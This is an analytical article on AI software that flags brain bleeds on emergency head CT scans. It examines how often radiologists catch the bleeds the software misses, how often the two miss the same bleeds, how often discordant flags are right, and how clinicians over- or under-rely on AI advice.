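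The same subtraction works for an older Austrian study, *FDA-approved deep learning software application versus radiologists with different levels of expertise* (Kau, Ziurlys and colleagues, 2022), in which a second-year resident read 2,188 scans under simulated time pressure. The software missed 68 of 214 bleeds. The resident had a sensitivity of 94.9%, or 11 misses, and so caught at least 57 of the 68 that the software missed. But the resident's own readings helped set the reference standard. A neuroradiologist ruled only on the scans where the resident and a certified radiologist disagreed, so a bleed that both overlooked did not count.

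In Erlangen, the software missed only one bleed, so the answer depends on that scan. Kiefer, Kopp and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model*, had two radiologists review 432 scans together with the patients' later course. They found 52 bleeds. The one the software had missed measured 4 by 2 mm. The original reports had missed four, and the paper does not state whether that bleed was among them.

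| Study | Who read the scans | Bleeds the software missed | Of those, caught by the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mabit and colleagues, night | Residents | 2 of 21 | 1 |
| Mabit and colleagues, all scans | Residents and senior radiologists, final reports | 11 of 98 | 11 |
| Pedrini and colleagues | Residents | 53 of 331 | 47 |
| Khoruzhaya and colleagues | Radiologists at 67 hospitals | 45 of 1,101 | 45 |
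| Kau and colleagues | One second-year resident | 68 of 214 | At least 57 |
| Antulov and colleagues | One first-year resident | 8 of 63 | At least 5 |
| VeriScout study | General radiologists | 6 of 78 | At least 1 |
| Endler and colleagues | Neuroradiologists | 8 of 197 | Unknown (0 to 8) |

### What helps a radiologist find an unflagged bleed?

Radiologists have a clear advantage with old blood. The Basel software flagged only nine of 27 chronic subdural bleeds. In Geneva, the software missed eight subdural bleeds that had faded or were fading, and the residents caught all eight. Seyam and colleagues credit earlier scans, the radiologist's experience, and frequent comparison with MRI. Even without an earlier scan, a radiologist may notice an old subdural bleed because it pushes the brain away from the skull.

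Coronal and sagittal images can help reveal a thin layer of blood on a nearly horizontal surface, such as the tentorium. An axial slice runs almost parallel to the layer and may show only a faint smear, while a coronal slice cuts across it and shows a line. How much this helps depends on the product. The Siemens program that Tombach and colleagues tested uses both coronal and axial images.

None of these studies withheld the extra images from some readers to measure how much the images help. The resident in Esbjerg had only anonymized 5 mm axial slices and still caught at least five of the software's eight misses. But this resident also reported a bleed on 72 of the 781 scans that had none. A reader who calls many doubtful spots a bleed will catch more of the software's misses but also raise more false alarms.

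In Geneva, 48 of the software's 53 misses were on scans that doctors had ordered mainly because they suspected a bleed, so the resident already knew to look for blood. Knowing this made no visible difference to the residents' sensitivity. They detected 96.4% of the bleeds when the main suspicion was a bleed and 97.1% when it was a blocked vessel.

Radiologists can miss bleeds even when they have more information. The Salzburg neuroradiologists had the patient's history, earlier scans and the software's result, but their reports missed twice as many bleeds as the software did. Some of those bleeds were so faint that only a later scan confirmed them.

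### Does the reader's experience matter?

Readers are hard to compare across these studies because the software also differed. A program that misses a third of all bleeds, as the Austrian study's did, probably leaves some easy ones for the radiologist, while one that misses only 2% leaves mostly tiny ones. A resident at one hospital could therefore catch a larger share of the software's missed bleeds than a neuroradiologist at another without being the better reader.

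Comparing two readers of the same scans is more informative. Järlevi and colleagues' results from Stockholm imply that first readers, mostly residents, caught 10 of the best product's 17 misses, while board-certified second readers caught 15. Experience probably explains part of that difference, but a second look can also find a missed bleed regardless of who does it.

Training before night duty may also matter. Geneva residents start writing preliminary emergency reports at the end of their second year, after at least a year of supervised training in body and brain CT. The Esbjerg resident had completed three months of neuroradiology. Residents at both sites caught most of the software's misses, but Esbjerg had only eight misses, too few to show whether the extra training helped.

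There is even less evidence on whether neuroradiologists catch more unflagged bleeds than general radiologists do. The Basel neuroradiologists' perfect record follows from the study's design, and the Salzburg and Sydney papers don't show how many of the software's misses the radiologists caught.

Mabit and colleagues suggest that hospitals might postpone the senior review of head-injury scans when residents work with the software, so that senior radiologists can read more critical cases first. But in their night sample, the resident and the software both missed one of the 21 bleeds, and the senior review caught it.

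## Do the two miss the same bleeds?

Radiologists report most of the bleeds that software misses, but they also report most bleeds overall. A radiologist who detects 95% of all bleeds should detect about 95% of the software's misses too, unless those bleeds are also harder than average for people. To find out whether they are, researchers have to count the bleeds that both missed, and they need at least one more reader to find those.

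### The Stockholm comparison

Järlevi and colleagues had five readings of every scan, two by radiologists and three by software. They collected emergency head CTs from a large Stockholm hospital between August and December 2022 and kept 3,902, one per patient. An on-call radiologist, usually a resident, had read each scan first, and a board-certified radiologist had read it again within a few days. Forty-nine people did the first readings and 30 did the second. The team sent the scans to three software companies, which ran their products at the default cutoffs. Aidoc let the team name its product, and the team called the other two products A and B. The hospital used none of the three at the time, so their flags could not have influenced the radiologists' reports.

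Both reports and all three products were negative on 3,517 scans, and the team accepted those as free of bleeding. A general radiologist with seven years' experience reviewed the images of the other 385, and a neuroradiologist decided the cases that remained doubtful. They confirmed a bleed on 176 scans and ruled one out on the other 209.

The first readers missed 24 of the 176 bleeds and the second readers missed eight. Aidoc missed 17 and product B missed 64. Product A also performed poorly. The calculations below exclude it because the paper gives two different counts of how many of the first readers' misses it caught.

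The team excluded patients who had brain tumors or had had a head CT in the previous two months. The second exclusion probably removed some follow-up scans of fading bleeds, where radiologists have an advantage over the software. Including those scans might have made the radiologists' misses differ more from the software's.

### How many joint misses would chance produce?

If the two sets of misses are unrelated, the software misses the same share of bleeds whether or not the radiologist caught them. The expected number of joint misses is then the number of bleeds multiplied by both miss rates. For the first readers and Aidoc:

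176 × (24 ÷ 176) × (17 ÷ 176) = 2.3

The actual number was seven. The paper does not print the four outcomes for this pair, but they follow from its totals.

| 176 bleeds | Aidoc flagged the scan | Aidoc did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **First reader reported a bleed** | 142 | 10 |
| **First reader reported no bleed** | 17 | 7 |

If the misses were unrelated, seven or more joint misses would occur only about three times in a thousand. Aidoc missed seven and caught 17 of the bleeds that the first reader missed (odds of 0.41). It missed ten and caught 142 of the bleeds that the first reader caught (odds of 0.07). The odds ratio is therefore 5.8, where 1 would mean no link. With only seven joint misses, this estimate is rough, and the data are compatible with a ratio anywhere from about 2 to 17.

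The calculation has to include only scans that show a bleed, because neither reader can miss a bleed on a scan without one. Using all 3,902 scans as the denominator would lower the expected number of shared misses to 0.1 and make the overlap look misleadingly enormous.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that hospitals run the same comparison before they give doctors a language model as a second opinion. In their invented example, the doctor is wrong in 9.5% of cases, the model in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. The shared error rate is 2.1 times the 0.71% expected if their errors were unrelated. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a tool if this ratio exceeds 1.2, and the ratio in Stockholm was 3.0.

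They also show how hard it is to demonstrate that errors are unrelated. At the error rates in their example, a doctor and a model with truly unrelated errors would pass the test in 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and in 60% of audits with 20,000. A hospital with a few dozen missed bleeds can detect a strong link between the radiologists' misses and the model's but can't rule out a modest one.

In a second study, from Geneva, Pedrini and colleagues counted 331 bleeds. The software missed 53 and the residents missed 12, including 6 that both missed. If the misses were unrelated, the expected number of joint misses would be 1.9. The odds ratio is again 5.8, but the close match is partly luck, because the Geneva estimate is as imprecise as the first.

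Studies that found no bleeds missed by both the software and the radiologists do not contradict this. In Poitiers, the software missed 11 of 98 bleeds and the final reports missed one, so if the misses were unrelated, the expected number missed by both would be 0.1. In Moscow, it would be 0.5. With numbers this small, a study would often find none even if the misses were strongly linked.

### How much does the software catch of what the reader missed?

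A hospital that uses software as a second reader needs to know what share of the radiologist's missed bleeds the software detects. This share is called the software's conditional sensitivity. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to fail on the same patients, the second test is less sensitive among patients the first called negative than it is overall. The table shows conditional sensitivity for five pairs of readers.

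| Reader and product | Joint misses expected if unrelated | Joint misses found | Software caught, of bleeds the reader caught | Software caught, of bleeds the reader missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm first readers, Aidoc | 2.3 | 7 | 93% (142 of 152) | 71% (17 of 24) |
| Stockholm first readers, product B | 8.7 | 21 | 72% (109 of 152) | 13% (3 of 24) |
| Stockholm second readers, Aidoc | 0.8 | 2 | 91% (153 of 168) | 75% (6 of 8) |
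| Stockholm second readers, product B | 2.9 | 5 | 65% (109 of 168) | 38% (3 of 8) |
| Geneva residents, Aidoc | 1.9 | 6 | 85% (272 of 319) | 50% (6 of 12) |

In every row, the software did worse on the bleeds the radiologist had missed. The second readers missed only eight bleeds, so their two rows are weak evidence on their own.

Overall sensitivity therefore overstates how many of the first readers' misses a product catches. Aidoc's overall sensitivity in Stockholm was 90.3%. At that rate, it would have caught about 22 of the first readers' 24 misses, but it caught 17. Product B's was 63.6%, so it would have caught about 15, but it caught three. Product B caught less than a fifth as many of these misses as Aidoc, although its overall sensitivity was about 70% of Aidoc's.

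The overlap also reduces the share of bleeds the two can detect together. If their misses were unrelated, the first reader, Aidoc or both would have found 98.7% of the bleeds, but they found 96.0%. This doesn't show whether radiologists would detect 96.0% when working with the software.

Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) describe in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* how the combined sensitivity of two tests depends on the correlation between their results among people who have the disease. In Stockholm that correlation was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical results. Even this low correlation tripled the number of bleeds that both the radiologists and the AI missed, because unrelated misses would rarely have coincided.

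Järlevi and colleagues are more hopeful. They write that software and radiologists "often make non-overlapping errors", so each can catch what the other misses. This was true of Aidoc, which flagged 17 of the first readers' 24 misses, while they caught ten of its 17. But when both are fairly good at finding bleeds, most of their misses won't overlap even if the misses are unrelated. Aidoc was still useful, but it and the first readers both missed seven of the same bleeds, when unrelated misses would have produced an overlap of about two.

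The paper suggests that the two weaker products might still be valuable as complements, because different designs fail in different ways. Product B's results give that suggestion little support. It caught only three of the 24 bleeds that the first readers had missed and raised false flags on 94 scans, while Aidoc caught 17 and raised false flags on 39.

Bleeds that a first reader misses are also hard for the next reader to find, and Aidoc did about as well on them as a second radiologist. The board-certified radiologists found 16 of the first readers' 24 misses (67%), slightly fewer than Aidoc did. They may have seen the first report, which would help explain why they missed none of the bleeds that the first readers had found.

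### Bleeds that nobody found

The seven joint misses are known only because second readers found five of them and products A and B found the other two. If the study had included only the first readers and Aidoc, it would have counted 169 bleeds and no joint misses. The first readers' sensitivity would have appeared to be 90% instead of 86%, and Aidoc's 94% instead of 90%.

Any bleed that both radiologists and all three products missed would be among the 3,517 scans that nobody reread. Järlevi and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider it unlikely that two radiologists both missed a clinically significant bleed. They describe the negative readings as the unanimous agreement of five independent readers. The readers may have worked separately, but their misses were not statistically independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of five statistically independent readers would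 be.

Any bleed hidden among the unanimous negatives was missed by both Aidoc and the first reader, so counting it would increase the overlap. If one in 500 of those negatives had a bleed, there would be seven more joint misses. Aidoc would then have caught 17 of the first readers' 31 misses, or 55% instead of 71%. Its overall sensitivity would fall much less, from 90% to 87%.

The count favors the software because a bleed that both radiologists missed could be among the 176 only if at least one product had flagged it. All three of product B's catches were among the eight such bleeds. Of the 16 bleeds that the second readers found without software, Aidoc caught 11 and product B caught none.

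No third reader checked the Berlin scans on which the report and the software agreed, so the number of bleeds both missed has to be estimated. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see what share is marked. If the two catches are unrelated, that share shows how much of the whole population the first catch included. Here the report and the software are the two catches.

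The Berlin reports and software both found 205 bleeds, the reports alone found 33, and the software alone found 29. If the misses were unrelated, the estimate would be:

33 × 29 ÷ 205 = 4.7

That would be about five missed bleeds among the 4,579 scans that both called negative, or roughly one in 1,000. Kundisch and colleagues would then be nearly right that such errors are extremely unlikely.

But the radiologists' catches and the AI's are probably related. Capture-recapture gives too low a total when a case in one source is more likely to be in the other, according to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of French health databases. The review recommends at least three sources, because data from only two can't be used to measure how strongly they depend on each other. In Stockholm, the second readers and the other products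 served as the extra sources.

As an illustration, one can apply the Stockholm odds ratio to Berlin by multiplying 4.7 by 5.8.

| Assumption about the Berlin misses | Joint misses | Share of all bleeds missed by reports | Share missed by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| No joint misses, as in the published rates | 0 | 10.9% | 12.4% |
| Unrelated misses | About 5 | 12% | 14% |
| Same odds ratio as in Stockholm (5.8) | About 27 | 19% | 20% |

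Twenty-seven joint misses would be about one in 170 of the scans that both called negative. That is rare, but it would almost double the number of bleeds that the reports missed. The uncertainty in the Stockholm odds ratio alone gives a range of about nine to 80 joint misses, and the two hospitals had different readers and patients, so 27 is not an estimate of what happened in Berlin. Even so, the calculation shows how much the published miss rates depend on an assumption that the Berlin data can't test.

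The missing cases also affect the comparison of where each side missed bleeds. In Berlin, reports missed more bleeds along the falx, and the software missed more under the skull vault. But each side's list of misses contains only bleeds that the other side caught. Any bleeds that both missed belong on both lists, and adding them would make the lists more alike.

### Why do misses coincide?

Two readers can miss the same bleeds without sharing any flaw, because some bleeds are harder to see. In an invented set of 176 bleeds, 160 are easy to see and 16 are hard. A radiologist and a program each miss 5% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones, and within each group their misses are unrelated. Each misses 16 bleeds, so multiplying their overall miss rates predicts about 1.5 joint misses. They would actually have 4.4 joint misses on average, nearly all of them hard bleeds.

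Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when they hoped that programs written separately for the same task would fail on different inputs. Amoei and colleagues recount a 1986 experiment in which researchers ran 27 such programs through a million tests each. The programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. A theoretical paper from the year before had explained why programs would fail together, which is that some inputs are harder for all of them.

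The Geneva data show part of this effect. Both the residents and the software missed a larger share of single-site bleeds than of bleeds at several sites. Calculating the number of joint misses expected by chance separately for each group raises it from 1.9 to 2.9. This difference between the groups therefore explains about a quarter of the excess over chance. Size and brightness probably explain more, but the paper does not give the numbers needed to check.

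The bleeds missed by human readers and by software are described in similar terms. The first readers in Stockholm mainly missed very small, shallow subdural bleeds over the top of the brain. In Geneva, 19 of the software's misses were fresh subdural bleeds 2 to 5 mm thick, mostly along the falx or the tentorium. The residents there missed three of the same thickness, two of them along the tentorium. In the British audit by Pettet and colleagues, the software missed nine subarachnoid bleeds, and reviewers called eight of them "small" or "tiny".

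The Salzburg scans showed the same pattern. Of the 197 bleeds, 104 were either scattered tiny spots in stroke-damaged tissue or subarachnoid blood on its own. These two types accounted for all eight bleeds the software missed and 11 of the 16 missed in the radiologists' reports, according to *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment*. But the radiologists could see the software's results, so they may have missed some bleeds because the software hadn't flagged them.

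CT itself causes some of the overlap. A thin layer of blood may fill only part of a slice's thickness, and the scanner then averages it with the darker fluid or brighter bone beside it. This weakens the contrast in the image that both the radiologist and the AI read. MRI shows many small bleeds better than CT, according to *Neuroimaging Characterization of Acute Traumatic Brain Injury with Focus on Frontline Clinicians*, a set of expert recommendations.

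Training may add to the overlap. Radiologists annotated the scans used to train all three Stockholm products. If an annotator overlooked a faint bleed, the program was given it as an example of normal tissue. Enough such examples would teach the program to ignore the kind of bleed that radiologists tend to overlook. None of these studies measured how often this happens, and the overlap seen in Stockholm and Geneva could arise simply because some bleeds are hard to detect.

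Research on mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, suggests that the overlap varies with the task. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) examined earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. Two radiologists had reported each image as normal, but a panel judged that about a quarter of the cancers were already visible. One program found 83% of these missed cancers and 90% of those the radiologists had detected. A second program found 80% and 87%, respectively. The drop is in the same direction as in Stockholm but smaller.

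A much smaller mammography study seems to show the opposite, but its result is about what chance would produce. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, the software did poorly on two of ten cancers and most of the radiologists were wrong on four. The paper emphasizes that the difficult cases differed, with only one cancer hard for both. If the errors were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 0.8 of a case.

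### What would make the misses differ?

People also miss bleeds that are not hard to see. One of the Geneva residents' 12 misses was a bleed 12 mm across in the brain tissue, which the software flagged. Interruptions, haste or a second injury elsewhere in the body can cause such misses but don't affect the software. The software is probably most useful for catching these misses, and their number will depend on the hospital's staffing and workload.

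Careful training labels can also help with small bleeds. In *Expert-level detection of acute intracranial hemorrhage on head computed tomography*, Kuo, Häne and colleagues (2019) trained a program on 4,396 scans from San Francisco hospitals. The blood in these scans was marked pixel by pixel, and two neuroradiologists verified the markings. The team tested the program on 200 other scans. Two neuroradiologists judged by consensus that 25 of these had a fresh bleed. Four practicing radiologists read the same 200 scans with no time limit.

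Five of the 25 bleeds were each missed by at least two of the four radiologists. All four missed one of these, a subdural bleed over the right side of the brain. The program found all five. Kuo and colleagues admit that the five were tiny and more likely to stay stable than to cause serious harm, but point out that a leaking aneurysm can also begin with a very small bleed.

The program's perfect score depends on the cutoff. The team reported the strictest one at which the program caught all 25 bleeds, so it and the radiologists could not miss the same bleed. At that setting, its specificity was 87%, or about 23 false alarms on the 175 scans without a fresh bleed. At the next stricter cutoff, the program raised only four false alarms and missed one bleed, a few faint spots in an area of abnormally dark white matter. That bleed was not one of the five, so the program could find bleeds that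 several radiologists missed without flagging everything doubtful.

Twenty-five bleeds is a small sample, and the test scans came from the same hospitals as the training scans. Even so, the result shows that software trained on radiologists' labels can catch bleeds that some radiologists miss. Specialists who mark each pixel see more than a general radiologist reading at a normal clinical pace, and the software can learn from what they marked. It is less likely to find bleeds that the specialists could not see.

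One way around that limit is to take the labels from a better scan. Gauriau, Bizzo and colleagues (2023), in *Head CT deep learning model is highly accurate for early infarct estimation*, did this for infarcts, areas of brain tissue that die when a vessel is blocked. In the first hours an infarct is very hard to see on CT but clear on a type of MRI. The team paired CT and MRI scans from 3,566 patients and trained a program to find on the CT the infarcts visible on the MRI. On 150 test scans it detected 96% of the infarcts, while three expert neuroradiologists detected 61% to 66%.

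At that setting the program was also wrong more often than the experts on scans without an infarct, with a specificity of 72% compared with their 90% to 92%. When the team counted only suspected infarcts of at least 1 mL, the program's specificity rose to 92%, matching the experts, and its sensitivity was still 82%. The program had therefore learned to use CT signs that the experts did not recognize. It correctly identified an infarct on two scans that all three experts had called negative, and one of those infarcts measured more than 125 mL.

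The same method might work for bleeds, since MRI shows many that radiologists overlook on CT. It would need many patients who had both scans close together, before the blood spread or cleared. Doctors usually order an MRI after a head injury only when the patient's condition is worse than the CT explains, so patients with both scans would not represent ordinary emergency patients. The program could also find only bleeds that leave some trace on the CT.

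## What happens when the software is right and the radiologist disagrees?

A correct flag helps the patient only if the radiologist acts on it. The radiologist may never open the flag, may receive it only after signing the report, or may decide that the software is wrong. A hospital can reduce unopened and late flags by changing how alerts reach the radiologist. Rejected flags are a harder problem because most flags that conflict with a radiologist's reading are false, and a radiologist who accepted them all would report many bleeds that don't exist.

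### Flags that nobody opened

*Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a check for unopened flags in a health system that ran the Aidoc software on urgent CT scans. The software looked for brain bleeds, neck fractures and blood clots in the lungs. Between March 2020 and September 2022, it processed 111,674 scans and flagged 12,412 of them.

A language-processing program compared the finished reports with the software's results. It selected a scan if the report was negative, the software rated a positive finding as highly probable, and nobody had viewed the software's output. The program then emailed the quality team, which arranged a second review. If the reviewer confirmed a missed diagnosis, staff added a correction to the report and documented that they had communicated the finding.

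Only 46 scans met all three criteria, and 26 of them (57%) showed an abnormality that the report had missed. That is about ten missed diagnoses a year, or one for every 4,300 scans. The 26 include bleeds, clots and fractures, and the abstract does not give the number of bleeds. Staff corrected 85% of these reports within 24 hours of the original signature, which is fast enough to call most patients back but too late to guide urgent treatment.

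The check took little work, since reviewers reopened fewer than two scans for each report they corrected. But it covered only flags that nobody had viewed, so the 26 missed diagnoses exclude every correct flag that a radiologist saw and rejected.

### Flags that arrive late

Sometimes radiologists don't have the software's result when they write their reports. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists at a national practice that reads scans remotely. They used CINA, a program that marks suspected blood on the images. In seven of the written comments, radiologists complained that the result came late or was missing when they dictated their reports.

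Five comments raised legal worries, including about flags that appear after the radiologist has signed the report. A flag that late can't improve the reading, but it leaves a record that the software detected a bleed. One radiologist wrote that the software "could potentially 'frame' me".

The survey did not count how many correct flags arrived too late. The *Cross-Check QA* workflow could catch some of them, because a radiologist can't have viewed a result before it arrived. Some of its 46 unopened flags may therefore have arrived late rather than been ignored. Radiologists could also wait for the software's result before signing, but a slow result would then delay an urgent report.

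### How often is a discordant flag right?

If the radiologist has seen the flag and still disagrees, it matters how often such flags are right. In Berlin, the software flagged 29 bleeds that the reports had missed and raised 88 false flags, so 29 of the 117 flags that contradicted the reports (25%) were right.

| Reports or readers, and software | Discordant flags | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
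| Yale reports, Aidoc | 28 | 16 | 57% |
| Stockholm first readers, Aidoc | 56 | 17 | 30% |
| Berlin reports, Aidoc | 117 | 29 | 25% |
| Stockholm second readers, Aidoc | 45 | 6 | 13% |
| Würzburg reports, Siemens prototype | 113 | 12 | 11% |
| Geneva residents, Aidoc | 107 | 6 | 6% |
| Moscow radiologists, several programs | About 304 | 12 | 4% |
| Stockholm first readers, product B | 97 | 3 | 3% |
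| Toronto reports, in-house program | 313 | 2 | 0.6% |

(The Stockholm, Geneva and Moscow rows assume that the radiologists had called every falsely flagged scan negative.)

Khoruzhaya and colleagues report that the software wrongly flagged 12.65% of the bleed-free Moscow scans, while radiologists wrongly reported a bleed on 0.17%. At the software's rate, someone looking for the 12 missed bleeds would have had to sort through about 292 false flags.

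How often the software is right in a disagreement also depends on who disagrees with it. In Stockholm, 30% of Aidoc's flags were right when the first reader had called the scan negative, but only 13% when the board-certified second reader had. The false flags were the same in both cases, but the second readers had missed fewer bleeds, which left fewer for the software to catch. In Geneva, the share of disputed flags that were right fell from 6% to zero once attendings had corrected the residents' reports.

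Discordant flags are right even less often because the software and the radiologists miss some of the same bleeds. If product B had caught as many of the first readers' misses as its overall sensitivity predicts, 14% of its discordant flags would have been right instead of 3%. For Aidoc, the same calculation predicts 36%, and the actual share was 30%. Estimates based on a product's overall sensitivity therefore overstate how often its discordant flags are right.

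### Why most flags are false when bleeds are rare

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many patients have a bleed. In *Deep learning to detect intracranial hemorrhage in a national teleradiology program* (2024), Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues found a bleed on 2.7% of scans, and 21% of the software's flags were correct. At that rate of bleeds, a program that detects 76% of them and wrongly flags 8% of other scans would have about the same share of correct flags. The table applies those two detection and false-flag rates to 10,000 scans, first with 2.7% bleeds and then with 15%, roughly the share at Yale, assuming that the radiologist misses 5% of the bleeds and that the software detects these as often as the rest.

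| Per 10,000 scans | 2.7% have a bleed | 15% have a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Real bleeds | 270 | 1,500 |
| Bleeds that the software flags | 205 | 1,140 |
| False flags | 778 | 680 |
| **Share of all flags that are right** | **21%** | **63%** |
| Flagged bleeds that the radiologist missed | 10 | 57 |
| **Share of discordant flags that are right** | **1.3%** | **7.7%** |

The software is equally accurate in both columns, but its flags are right three times as often in the column where bleeds are more common. Del Gaizo cites another research group, which calls this result the "accuracy paradox" because software that performs well in tests seems inaccurate to its users when so many of its alerts are false.

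The shares in the bottom row are much lower than those for all flags because most correct flags mark bleeds that the radiologist has already seen. Among the rest, false flags far outnumber correct ones. In the first column, only about one discordant flag in 80 is correct. A hospital that tells its radiologists that 21% of flags are correct is giving them the wrong number for deciding what to do when they disagree with a flag.

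### When is it reasonable to reject a flag?

Even a flag that is probably wrong can justify another look. In Berlin, the software found a bleed in about 0.6% of the scans with a negative report. Among those that it flagged, 25% had a bleed, about forty times as many. In Stockholm, a flag from Product B raised the chance of a missed bleed from roughly 0.6% to 3%. The harm that a missed bleed can cause outweighs the little time it takes to look again, so dismissing a flag without checking the images is hard to defend when the chance is 25% and debatable when it is 3%.

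The 25% is an average over all discordant flags, including those on spots that are easy to explain, so it no longer applies after that second look. If the flag marks a calcification that looked the same on last year's scan, the chance of a bleed is close to zero, and rejecting the flag is correct. If the radiologist finds a faint line along the tentorium and can't say what it is, the chance may be well above 25%. A colleague's opinion, a repeat CT or an MRI may then be worthwhile.

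Accepting a false flag can also hurt a patient. If a radiologist calls a calcified vessel a bleed because the software flagged it, a stroke patient may not receive a clot-dissolving drug. Other patients may spend an unnecessary night in the hospital.

Disagreements are frequent enough to shape how radiologists see the software. Suppose a radiologist reads 20 head CTs in a shift. At the Berlin rates, the software would raise a flag the radiologist disagreed with about once every two shifts, and such a flag would be correct about once every eight or nine shifts. With product B, disagreements would be about as frequent, but the software would be right only about once every 65 shifts.

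Radiologists may also learn too little from their mistakes. A radiologist who rejects a correct flag on a small bleed may never find out, because many such patients recover without another scan. To the radiologist, the mistake then looks the same as correctly rejecting a false flag. Unless someone reviews these disagreements, the radiologist can come away thinking that the software is wrong even more often than it is. The *Cross-Check QA* workflow provides that review for unopened flags, and a hospital could extend it to a sample of the rejected ones.

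### What happens when clinicians reject correct advice?

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, ran an experiment on this question with head CTs. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 novices, including physicians from other specialties and medical trainees. They came from ten countries and had a mean age of 28.5, so many were early in their careers.

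Each participant assessed the same 50 cases in three separate sessions, in random order. Each case included a scan and information about the patient. Participants received no advice in one session, saw the software's result in another, and saw the result with annotated images in a third. They decided whether the patient had a bleed and rated their confidence. The advice was correct in 80% of cases, according to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a physician's summary of the published trial.

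In the trial, under-reliance meant giving a final answer that conflicted with correct advice, and over-reliance meant following incorrect advice. Under-reliance reduced diagnostic performance more than over-reliance did. It was also associated with high uncertainty, so participants tended to go against correct advice on cases they found difficult.

The finding that under-reliance did more harm overall doesn't show that clinicians resist good advice more readily than they accept bad advice, because 80% of the advice was correct. Participants could reject correct advice in 40 of the 50 cases, but could follow wrong advice in only ten. If they answered wrongly in 10% of the 40 and 30% of the ten, under-reliance would account for four errors and over-reliance for three, even though wrong advice was three times as likely to lead to an error.

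How often the software is right in a disagreement depends on the clinician's accuracy as well as its own, so high overall accuracy is not enough reason for a radiologist to usually defer to it. Suppose the software is right on 80% of scans and its errors are unrelated to the clinician's. If the clinician alone would be right on 70% of scans, the software is right in 63% of their disagreements. If the clinician would be right on 95%, the software is right in only 17%. A novice would then do better by following the software when they disagree, while an expert would do better by keeping the original answer unless a second look gave a reason to change it.

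Results from other diagnostic tasks also suggest that medical professionals under-use good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) reports simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals read knee MRIs, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and other tests before seeing the AI's opinion. The advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points. Ignoring correct advice was more common than following incorrect advice, and it reduced accuracy more.

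Radiologists may have trouble judging how much weight to give the software's predictions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading.

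When the software flags a bleed that the radiologist doesn't see, these two mistakes have opposite effects. A radiologist who gives the software too little weight will reject correct flags. Assuming that the software's errors are independent of the radiologist's makes the flag seem like stronger evidence than it is, because the software does worse on bleeds that radiologists miss. Training radiologists only to trust the software more would correct just the first mistake.

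### Do annotations help?

Annotations give the radiologist something specific to check. Without them, a radiologist who sees a flag on a normal-looking scan has to search the whole head again. In the trial by Gaube and colleagues, annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially on the more difficult cases with a bleed. Novices in particular found annotated advice more useful than advice without annotations.

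Yesil reports that correct annotated advice raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no advice (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). For a clinician who would otherwise get 80% of cases right, that would raise accuracy to about 88%. But the figure covers only cases where the advice was correct, so it overstates the benefit of software that is sometimes wrong. It also combines the effect of the verdict with that of the annotations.

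Participants read each case about two seconds faster with correct annotated advice than without advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yesil suggests that checking the annotations takes up the time they might otherwise save. If so, participants were using the annotations as intended, to verify the software's answer.

An earlier experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), found that correct annotated advice helped only physicians who were not radiologists. The 106 radiologists were already accurate on most of the cases and had little room to improve. Participants knew that their answers would not affect a real patient, which may have changed how willing they were to go against the advice. The same concern applies to the head CT trial.

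Marks on an image can also make wrong AI advice convincing. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a chest X-ray study in which physicians saw either a local explanation, which highlighted part of the image, or a global one. Local explanations led radiologists and other physicians to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly, whether or not it was right. When the advice was wrong, physicians were correct only 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones.

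For bleeds, the benefit of a box around the suspicious spot probably depends on what is inside it. A box around a calcified falx lets a radiologist quickly dismiss a false flag, and one around a real 3 mm bleed can reveal what the radiologist missed at first. If the spot is ambiguous, the box doesn't help identify it but may still make the software seem more certain.

### Does trust change with use?

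Only two of the 65 teleradiologists (3.1%) in Del Gaizo's survey said they trusted the software's output when it conflicted with their first impression, and neither was a neuroradiologist. About half (50.8%) trusted it when it agreed with them, which is when it is least useful for finding missed bleeds.

Their distrust makes sense in a practice where bleeds are rare, because a larger share of the flags there are false. Only 18.5% thought false flags were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and a third of respondents, including just over half of neuroradiologists, thought the time spent on them outweighed the benefits. Still, 35% of all respondents agreed the software made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift. Some radiologists evidently don't trust a conflicting flag but find it useful as a prompt to look again.

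The survey did not measure what these radiologists did when a flag appeared. A radiologist who answers "no" to the question about trust may still inspect every flagged spot and change the report after confirming a bleed. The survey also covered only one product in one practice, and people with complaints may have been more willing to respond.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied a different disease, pulmonary embolism, which is a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. It followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans. In the first year after the software arrived, they rejected 30% of its flags. That fell to 12% by the second year and then leveled off.

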